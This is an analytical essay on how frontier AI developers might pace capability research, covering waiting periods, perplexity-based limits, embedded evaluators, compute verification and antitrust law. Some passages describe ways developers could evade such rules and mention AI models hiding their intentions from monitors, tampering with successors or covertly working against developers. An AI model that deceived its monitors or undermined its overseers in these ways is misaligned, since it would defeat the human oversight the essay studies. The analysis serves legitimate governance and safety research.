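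OpenAI was still competing with the other frontier developers in late 2026. On 30 November it published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. The piece discusses how developers should work together on safety but doesn't mention the promise. Altman and Brockman write that developers must continue to compete, and that they would rather see many companies succeed than one win a race. Counting on OpenAI to step aside would be unwise.

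### The waiting period

On the same day, Amodei included speed limits on recursive self-improvement among five principles for American law, and announced that Anthropic was trying out a short version of such a limit. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that for 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers may not use that model for work meant to make future models more capable. They may use it then for safety and security research, once Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, after a large improvement in capability.

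The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time. Amodei thinks even a short wait is useful, because it stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

The exemption makes this a direct form of differential acceleration. During the wait, alignment researchers can use the company's best model, while capability researchers have to use an older one. Alignment researchers also get time to study the new model before the company uses it to help develop the next. The developer still finishes the new model on schedule and gives it to alignment researchers first, whereas a general slowdown might hold back their work by denying them newer models. The rule would still delay later models somewhat.

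How much a wait slows capabilities depends on how quickly AI models are improving one another. Imagine a developer whose models do all the capability research, at a speed proportional to the capability of the model they run on. Improved models appear continuously, and without a wait capability grows at rate k. With a wait of L, the best model that capability researchers may use is L old. If capability now grows at rate s, that model has only e^(−sL) times the capability of the newest one, so

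s = k × e^(−sL).

The table applies this formula to two invented cases. Without a wait, capability would double every four months in the first and every month in the second.

| Wait | Doubling time, slower case | Doubling time, faster case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 1 month |
| 14 days | 4.3 months | 1.3 months |
| 60 days | 5.2 months | 2.0 months |
| 90 days | 5.7 months | 2.4 months |

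The wait has more effect when models improve one another faster, because it then makes up a larger share of the time each doubling takes. This fits Amodei's comparison of a waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In the slower case, a 60-day wait would also give alignment researchers a model about 30% more capable than the one capability researchers were using.

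Human researchers and older models keep working on capabilities during a real wait, so the effect should be smaller than in this extreme case. METR examined Anthropic's research from August to October 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. If people still do much of the work, that would help explain why Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay full automation by only about two months.

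A developer could weaken the rule without openly breaking it. The 14 days begin when training is complete, so capability researchers could use a nearly finished version of the model beforehand. Under the proposed law, a developer could improve its models in steps too small to count as large. It could also ask the new model for research ideas during the wait, describe this as safety work, and pass the ideas to its capability researchers afterwards. And if the developer would have spent the first two weeks testing the model anyway, a 14-day wait would barely delay it.

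### Amodei's other principles

Under Amodei's other four principles, as Mynavi News describes them, developers would have to assess the risks of a frontier model before training it, using it internally or releasing it, and disclose serious incidents that it causes. A government agency, or a tester with a government licence, would test the models and audit the developers. Independent evaluators would work inside each company. Models would have to meet safety and security standards that match their level of capability, and the authorities could stop a developer from training or deploying one that didn't.

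This last principle would tie the speed of capability research most closely to progress in safety. A waiting period ends after a set number of days, whether or not anyone has learned how to control the new model. In the 10-unit example, researchers might still be nearly 2 units short when the period ended. Under a safety standard, the developer would have to wait until researchers had finished all 10 units, if the agency could tell that the work was incomplete.

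Amodei wants these rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier. An earlier Anthropic framework contains a possible definition of that group. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would cover developers that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

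In passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new rules. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but worries that companies could produce risk assessments that satisfy the law without revealing much. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for a California law and another that it treats as its real policy.

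### Limits tied to capability

Altman and Brockman proposed that developers accept limits on how far superintelligence exceeds human ability, because even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if people could not understand it. These limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They also proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

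For the first threshold, they would focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman wrote that monitorability and alignment would limit progress in the near term, but that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it wants AI to be. Better alignment research could therefore lift the early limits, but not necessarily the later ones.

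OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made a more specific proposal eight days earlier, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would agree on a first limit and not cross it until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to current chain-of-thought monitoring. Unlike a waiting period or a fixed pause, this would give a company that wants to build stronger models a commercial reason to spend more on alignment research.

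Pachocki also wants developers to agree on how to examine safety cases by the time they first use the next generation of models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or a training run is safe enough to go ahead. Coordinated pausing lets development continue unless a test finds danger, whereas requiring a safety case stops development unless developers can show that it is safe enough. Poor tests would therefore let dangerous models through under coordinated pausing, but would hold back safe ones if a safety case were required.

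A safety case is especially hard to make before training, because nobody has yet seen what the model can do. Pachocki writes that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear as OpenAI's models improved. A developer would therefore need to rely less on forecasts and more on precautions, such as isolating the model, testing it at intervals and being ready to stop training.

### Measuring capability by how well a model predicts text

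Developers who agree to a common limit need a common way to measure their models against it, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, alongside other tests. A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and better models have lower perplexity. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

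OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number. On OpenAI code kept out of training, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.

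Perplexity has remained informative since GPT-2, whereas ordinary tests stop being useful once models get nearly everything right. It also reflects more efficient training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. But Pachocki points out that developers use different data to train and test their models, that perplexity doesn't measure any task people care about, and that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Near that minimum, a small improvement in perplexity could bring a large increase in ability, so a series of evenly spaced limits would allow bigger and bigger jumps in ability.

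The most serious weakness of a limit on perplexity is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In that time, OpenAI's models improved mainly because later training taught them to reason through problems before answering. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of this progress. Developers who adopted such a limit now could keep making models more capable by moving effort to later training.

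Developers also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total score of 700. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 875, their average scores per token are 0.70 and 0.80. A limit of 0.70 would stop only the first, although neither model is better. Averaging over characters instead would fix this, but developers would still need to agree on which text to use. Microsoft's head of AI similarly objected that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

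Even with better measurement, the harder decisions would remain. Pachocki didn't suggest a number or date for the first limit. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that he didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. The milestone could also distort the research it is meant to encourage. OpenAI has found that penalising a model for mentioning cheating can teach it to hide its intentions. If a company could not build a stronger model until its current one looked easy to monitor, it would be under pressure to train the current model to look that way.

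### Who decides what counts as safety work?

Pausing schemes, computing-share pledges and waiting periods all require someone to decide which work counts as safety and which as capabilities. Anthropic makes that decision itself under its 14-day rule. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei suggests in his essay that an evaluator could judge which work qualifies, but he doesn't promise that anyone will check compliance or publish a log of which jobs used the new model.

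Testing whether a new model would sabotage its developer is clearly safety work, and making it write software faster is clearly capability work. RLHF is harder to classify because it serves both purposes. A developer could benefit a lot from this uncertainty under a computing-share pledge. In Gan's scenario, suppose that 15 of the 50 percentage points used for capability research go to training that also makes models more obedient. By calling that training safety work, the developer could raise its reported safety share from 5% to 20% without changing how it uses its computing power.

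Automated alignment research is even harder to separate from capabilities work. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study worked to raise a safety score. Given a different score, much the same agents could look for ways to make models more capable. A developer could therefore spend a waiting period building better automated researchers for alignment, then use them for capabilities when the period ended. But this kind of alignment research also gains the most from early access to a strong model, so excluding it from the exemption would lose much of the exemption's benefit.

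If the rule depends on a project's purpose, researchers can describe almost anything as safety work. A regulator could instead look at results, and refuse the exemption to any method that makes a model much better on tests of general ability. That would catch a method like RLHF, but might miss ideas or software that become useful only later. It would also discourage good alignment methods that also improve the product.

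It may be easier to control who can use the results. Safety teams could use the new model freely, but capability teams would not see the results of that work until the waiting period ended. An outsider with a log of every job could check this without judging anyone's motives. The rule would only delay the overlap between the two kinds of work, because useful results would still reach capability researchers eventually. Developers would also need to keep the teams apart, which is awkward when people move between them or do both jobs.

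A limit on capability avoids much of this difficulty because it applies to a model regardless of why the developer built it. But someone still has to decide whether the developer has met the safety milestone. A company that has already paid for its next training run is unlikely to judge this impartially. An embedded evaluator would have less to gain from deciding that the milestone had been met, but would need to understand the research well enough to challenge the people doing it.

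### Too weak or too strict?

Some safety researchers think these limits are far too loose. Common Dreams (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, said AI progress could still accelerate dramatically under Amodei's proposals. The invented cases above partly support him. If capability now doubles every four months and automation would cut that to one month, a 60-day wait would keep the doubling time at two months, still twice as fast as today. Keeping it at four months would require a wait of about eight months.

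Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to any system of approving models one at a time. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This is a strong argument against approval based on a few tests, but a weaker one against a rule that stops development whenever the evidence is inconclusive. However, a regulator that applied such a rule strictly might not approve anything for years.

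The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go further. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. A permanent ban would avoid having to separate safety work from capability work, but it would require a definition of superintelligence, and so would face much the same measurement problem as OpenAI's limits.

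Others doubt that Anthropic wants the law Amodei describes. Charlie Bullock, of the policy organisation LawAI, agreed with much of the essay but noted that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, a draft from October. According to Tech Trenches, that draft would let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Nathan Calvin objected that the draft seemed to set an "enormously high bar" for blocking a model, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei's new principles would let the authorities act much earlier, when a model's safeguards did not match its abilities. He has promised to make passing them one of his top priorities, and Anthropic could support that promise by backing a bill that includes them.

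The opposite complaint is that the limits would protect companies already ahead. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026), a column about Amodei's September essay, argues that large firms can absorb the cost of regulation and influence common standards more easily than new competitors can. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, made a similar criticism of the November principles. He added that Amodei had said a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it.

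Thresholds like those in Anthropic's earlier framework would answer part of the complaint by exempting most start-ups. They would not help a company that spends heavily to catch up, because it would face the same rules as the leaders but have less money to comply with them. A waiting period would burden such a company less than audits would, since it can copy what the leaders have published while they wait. Le Pogam's point about officials applies to any law that lets an agency block a model and is a good reason to give the agency narrow powers and clear procedures.

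A law of this kind would also bind only American developers, who Amodei says are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 60-to-90-day wait delayed them by the two months that Lifland estimates, it would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead. That is a substantial loss for anyone who wants America to stay ahead, but the delay is small compared with the several years of slowdown that Lifland thinks alignment needs.

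## How could anyone check that developers keep their promises?

A promise to limit the pace of AI development mostly concerns work that companies keep secret. Customers know when a developer releases a model, but not when it started training the model, how long its own researchers have been using it, or how much of its computing power goes to alignment work. If nobody outside the company can see these things, its rivals can't check whether it is keeping its promise.

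### What an outsider would need to see

| Promise | Evidence needed | An easy way to hide a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone a training run | When each large run starts and how much computing power it uses | Train in a cluster that nobody has listed |
| Keep a new model out of capability research for a time | A log of the model's jobs and of who receives the results | Describe capability research as safety work |
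| Give safety a fixed share of resources | Total staff and computing power, and what each project uses | Leave something out of the total |
| Stop at a capability limit | Test results for the strongest internal model | Show the tester an older model |

A promise to postpone a large training run is probably the easiest of these to check. Such a run occupies thousands of processors for weeks, and outsiders can roughly estimate a data centre's size from satellite images and electricity use. But a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its processors are training a model or answering customers' questions, so an inspector still needs records from inside.

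Internal use of an unreleased model is harder to detect. Researchers can start using a new model to work on its successor the day it finishes training, without a rival noticing. Only a log of the model's jobs would reveal a breach of Anthropic's 14-day wait.

Checking a promise to devote a share of resources to safety requires accurate figures for both the amount used on safety and the total. If a company uses 20 units of computing power on safety and reports a total of 100, its share looks like 20%. If it also rents 100 unreported units for capabilities work, the true share is 10%. Staff are harder to count than processors, because one researcher may work on both safety and capabilities in the same week.

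Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders saw little of this. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave METR two versions of the model, the model's raw chain of thought, and answers to a questionnaire. METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. An evaluator in that position can test what a model does, but can't see how the developer trained or uses it.

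METR had seen somewhat more for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the dangers from AI agents inside companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, which would be necessary for checking a capability limit. But the study covered the four weeks to 16 March, and METR didn't publish it until 19 May. The public would have learned of anything that happened on the first day three months later, far too late to stop a breach of a 14-day wait.

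### How quickly a breach has to come to light

Delay in detection matters because a developer that secretly breaks an agreement keeps the lead it gains before its rivals find out. Fudenberg and Koh calculate the longest delay at which an agreement can still hold. In an extension of their two-firm model, new capability stays hidden for a fixed time, L, until the firm deploys it. A firm that keeps the agreement moves at the speed of safety progress, g, and a firm that cheats moves at full speed, 1, so the cheating firm leads by (1 − g) × L when its rival finds out. The rival then races too, but can't catch up because both firms are now moving at full speed.

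Whether a developer gains by cheating depends on the risk of disaster once capability passes the safety threshold. If the risk is below the lower of the two cutoffs in the main model, no agreement to pace can hold, however quickly others detect a breach. If it is above the upper cutoff, an agreement can hold however long detection takes, because a developer that cheats is too likely to destroy its own future profits. Between the cutoffs, an agreement can hold only if others detect a breach within a certain time.

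With a constant risk λ, the maximum comes from comparing two values. Pacing forever is worth 1 / (r − g(α − β)), where r is the discount rate, α is the rate at which a firm's profit rises with its own capability, and β is the rate at which it falls with its rival's. Cheating is worth

1/a − e^(−aL) × (1/a − 1/b),

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. If the rival found out immediately, cheating would be worth 1/b. If it never found out, cheating would be worth 1/a, which is more. The longest tolerable delay is the one at which cheating is worth exactly as much as pacing.

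If α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and pacing is worth 0.400.

| Risk | Cheating, if the rival finds out at once | Cheating, if it never finds out | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.444 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |

Fudenberg and Koh don't report these figures, which are calculated from their formula. One unit of time is how long a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. If that takes ten years, an agreement can survive a delay of about six years at a risk of 0.9, but only ten or eleven months at 0.6. If everything in the model happened ten times as fast, the limits would be about seven months and one month. A report that took three months, as METR's pilot could, would then be soon enough at a risk of 0.9 but too late at 0.6.

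Monitoring has to be fastest when the danger is only moderate, because a firm that is less afraid of disaster has more to gain from a short period of cheating. If two developers disagreed about the risk, monitoring would probably have to be fast enough to deter the less worried one. Even very fast detection makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because in this version of the model it is also stable for both firms to race, however short the delay in detection.

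The extension leaves out some reasons for watching unreleased models, because it assumes that a hidden model is harmless and earns nothing until the company deploys it. Real developers use unreleased models to speed up their own research, and these models can also do damage. The extension also assumes that a rival always discovers the breach after the fixed delay, whereas a real inspector might miss it or accuse an honest company. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator could shorten the delay by tracking a company's progress before it deploys anything.

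### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside a developer with almost as much access as an employee. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tests whether models secretly pursue aims of their own, makes the case for them in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A model may already be dangerous while only its developer is using it, for instance by tampering with its successor. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, and evaluators cannot check those by testing the model alone.

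Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in his essay of September 2026, and Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Six days later, Anthropic made its first appointment, the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic describes evaluators who can observe models during training, follow decisions about them, speak directly to employees and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. That access would provide much of the evidence needed for a pacing agreement. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. But Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them.

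In October, Anthropic gave METR the closest access an outside evaluator has had so far. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings about risks, incidents and practices. METR may publicly dispute a redaction. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outsiders published because they feared trade secrets would leak.

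Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish some safety information because criminals could use it or because it is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. An evaluator can examine such information and publish only a conclusion. This suits a pacing agreement well, because rivals don't need to know how large a training run was as long as someone they trust can tell them whether it broke the limit.

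METR could therefore probably check Anthropic's 14-day wait. Measuring pace is harder. METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, which is too wide a range to tell whether a company had kept a promise to slow down by a fifth.

### OpenAI's four evaluators

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Their work is narrower than METR's at Anthropic, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

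| Evaluator | Developer | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | General risk assessment | No customer data, privileged material or model design |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review of a report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Four months, with staff whom OpenAI has approved |
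| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That run only, in the first phase |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Interpretability during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners. But he argues that the access is "nothing like employee level", since the projects are short and the evaluators can speak to only some of the staff. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A pacing agreement would depend on that check more than any other. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment and access to internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is smaller.

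Other researchers object to the same limits. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none could read the staff's work discussions on Slack. According to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an unapproved employee who approaches it. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

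Some of the strongest criticism comes from former OpenAI safety staff. Tomek Korbak, a lead author of the 2025 paper on readable reasoning, was the company's technical contact for two outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later fired him and two colleagues. He now calls Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni, one of those colleagues, recalled outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public. Fired employees may judge the company harshly, but the published terms support them on the main point.

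Apollo's own account, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), is more positive. Six Apollo researchers at OpenAI will examine whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo will see relevant code, data and training results, and can question intermediate versions of models. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unflattering.

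Apollo considers its right to explain these limits publicly an essential part of the deal. The explanation lets readers tell whether Apollo looked and found nothing or was unable to look. A rival developer would need to know this when deciding whether to keep holding back.

In his review of Amodei's November essay, Mowshowitz judged that the commitment to embedded evaluators "has not entirely survived contact with reality" at either company. He thinks even a developer with no safety failures to hide has intellectual property to protect. The problem is therefore likely to outlast these first contracts. A pacing agreement would make it worse, because the most useful evidence about pace is also what competitors most want to know.

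Evaluators may also hesitate to criticise a company they depend on. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and decide what those evaluators may see. METR's *Featured Research* page states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers have given it access to their models and the credits needed to run them. Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and he considers Goodfire's role much like contract work. Accenture expects to invest heavily alongside the company it will assess. An agreement among rivals would be more credible if the rivals chose the evaluator together and paid it from a common fund.

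### The White House Accord

The US government has also sought voluntary commitments from developers. In August 2026 it introduced a framework that lets it review frontier models, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the rules were not public.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns the developer xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to set up strong internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and form a board committee to consider reports from its internal and external auditors. The Accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Its text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’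 AI development*.

At the meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. CNA reports that by the December deadline each company is also to form an internal team and announce a process for monitoring alignment, so that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By the January deadline, they "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

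None of this limits the pace of capability research. A company could double that pace and still keep every promise in the Accord. ynet's *בכירי חברות ה-AI חתמו על הסכם עם טראמפ* quotes, in Hebrew, the passage that comes closest to a limit. It requires internal controls to monitor what models can do as well as whether they follow their intended goals. If all six companies measured capability in the same way and their auditors checked the results, those records could later support a common capability limit. But each company writes its own standards, and its auditor's findings go to the company's own board, so rivals would learn little from them.

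AP notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. One of the critics it quotes, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants legal liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics" that lead developers to take risks. The Accord may also have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company wrote when announcing its four evaluators that they support its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz points out that the announcement didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

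### Checking how developers use computing power

An evaluator who relies on a company's own records can miss work that the company leaves out of them. Checks on the company's chips could catch some of this work. Yonadav Shavit proposed such a system in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory, and the developer would keep a detailed record of every large training run. An inspector would later take snapshots from some of the chips and ask the developer which run each came from. To test the answer, the inspector could repeat short stretches of the recorded training and see whether they produced the same model.

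Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of a company's chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run. A random sample of 30 chips has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one of the 10,000. But sampling cannot find a run on chips that the inspector doesn't know about, so Shavit also wanted governments to track the supply of chips to prevent anyone from building up a large hidden stock.

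Snapshots would work best for checking a ban on training above a certain size. They could also show that a new model was running during a waiting period, but not whether it was doing alignment research or designing its successor. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to identify, because the model spends much of its time producing answers to learn from, which can look like ordinary service to customers if a monitor sees only the chips. For promises about shares of computing power, inspectors would still need to read job records and talk to the people who ordered the work.

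In 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, described six largely independent ways for states to check large-scale AI development, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues found the approach promising, but noted that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against determined cheating. In their July 2026 letter, the developers' employees were still asking for help to build the tools for pacing.

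One of the bills that Amodei supports, on chip security, addresses the simpler problem of confirming where exported chips are. That would help inspectors find hidden stockpiles, but they couldn't tell from a chip's location what it is computing.

For now, checking depends mainly on employees, who know what their company is training and how it uses its newest models. A breach of a pacing agreement would be hard to hide from all of them, but they will report one only if they can do so safely. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason for firing the three OpenAI researchers was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. He takes no position on whether the firings were justified, but expects them to discourage others from speaking to evaluators. Legal protection for employees who report a breach to an agreed inspector would reduce the fear of speaking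 up, and developers could offer it by contract long before the hardware is ready.

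## Does competition law allow developers to coordinate?

Even if developers trusted one another to slow down, their agreement to do so might be illegal. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) is based on the idea that customers do best when rival companies decide separately what to make, when to sell it and how much to charge. Companies that decide these things together can charge more, or offer less, without losing customers to each other. An agreement among AI developers to build stronger models more slowly looks like an agreement to offer less, whatever their reasons.

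### Two ways of judging an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on such agreements, forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". American courts treat some kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, without asking whether the agreement did any harm or had a good purpose. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output normally fall into this category. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, by weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

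Even an agreement on prices can avoid the stricter treatment if it is part of a genuine joint project. According to Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry*, chemical companies that merely agree on what to pay their suppliers break American law outright, but companies that run a joint venture may agree on the terms for the materials the venture buys.

The rule of reason is difficult for AI developers because it weighs effects on competition, not on safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers stopped its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. An unnamed antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision arguably prevents courts and agencies from accepting safety as compensation for lost competition. Developers would therefore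 have a better chance arguing that joint testing gives customers better products than arguing that it prevents a catastrophe.

The Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general all enforce these laws. Companies and individuals can also sue, and those who win normally receive three times their losses. Private claims can far exceed official penalties even without this multiplier. In 2020 the European Commission fined several buyers of ethylene, a chemical used in plastics, €260 million for coordinating their price negotiations. By mid-2026, sellers were claiming more than €10 billion, according to Mondaq.

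### Where four kinds of cooperation fall

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that most safety cooperation between developers would probably survive a challenge in an American court, with an agreed pause as the main exception.

| Cooperation | Likely treatment | Main legal danger |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing test results | Rule of reason | Revealing prices, release dates or product plans |
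| Joint alignment research | Rule of reason | Side agreements about products or customers |
| A common safety standard | Rule of reason | Requirements that shut out competitors |
| An agreed limit on pace | Possibly illegal per se | The limit itself restricts output |

Testing a rival's unreleased models would be legally riskier than the tests OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's public models in 2025, because the tester could work out the rival's commercial plans.

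Joint research can breach competition law if companies attach other agreements to it. Felstead points out that two developers would be dividing the market if they agreed that one would serve businesses and the other consumers to avoid duplicating each other's safety work. If they set a minimum price to fund their safety research, that would be price-fixing.

Safety standards can also keep competitors out. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* observes that a company that helps decide how safe a model must be gains influence over when its rivals can release their models. Restricted access to a model raises a similar problem. Members of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic consortium that searches critical infrastructure for security weaknesses, can use a version of the company's Mythos model that most of their competitors can't. ProMarket warned that such a coalition could become a front for an illegal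 cartel, a group of companies that agree not to compete.

How the law treats a pause depends on how developers arrange it. Felstead goes through the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett describe:

- If each developer pauses voluntarily, there is little antitrust risk, because Section 1 applies only to agreements.
- A contract to pause together carries a considerable risk, since the parties promise one another to restrict research and supply.
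- A shared auditor only partly solves this problem. One company's failed test would still oblige the others to stop, but independent tests with fixed criteria would give developers an argument for the rule of reason.
- If the law requires a pause, developers that obey it don't violate antitrust law.

The argument for a shared auditor relies on an analogy with sports leagues. Teams have to agree on rules to have a game to sell, so the Supreme Court has declined to treat every such agreement as illegal per se. Developers would have to show that their products similarly depend on the pause, which seems hard because they have been selling AI models for years without one.

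OpenAI's promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival may also be only partly lawful. OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own. But the rival would presumably have to accept OpenAI's help, and Felstead thinks the resulting arrangement might count as an illegal agreement to limit output.

The weakest form of coordination is therefore the safest legally. Anthropic can impose a 14-day wait on itself and hope that others follow. American courts don't infer a conspiracy just because rivals watch one another and behave alike. Public promises might be enough if each firm does best by matching its rival, as at intermediate levels of danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In a prisoner's dilemma, firms need an enforceable contract, such as an assurance contract, but courts won't enforce a contract that is illegal.

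### Existing protection and proposed reforms

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already gives some protection to companies that do research together. It requires courts to judge joint research contracts and organisations that set standards under the rule of reason. Ventures that notify the Department of Justice and the FTC can also limit their liability to the losses they actually cause, instead of three times those losses.

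The Act would suit a project to design tests for deception, but it may not cover a pause because it excludes agreements that restrict how members market or supply their products. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies considering such agreements, also describes the Act's protection as partial. Felstead would amend the Act to permit pauses that respond to specific dangers, provided they are temporary, transparent and open to review.

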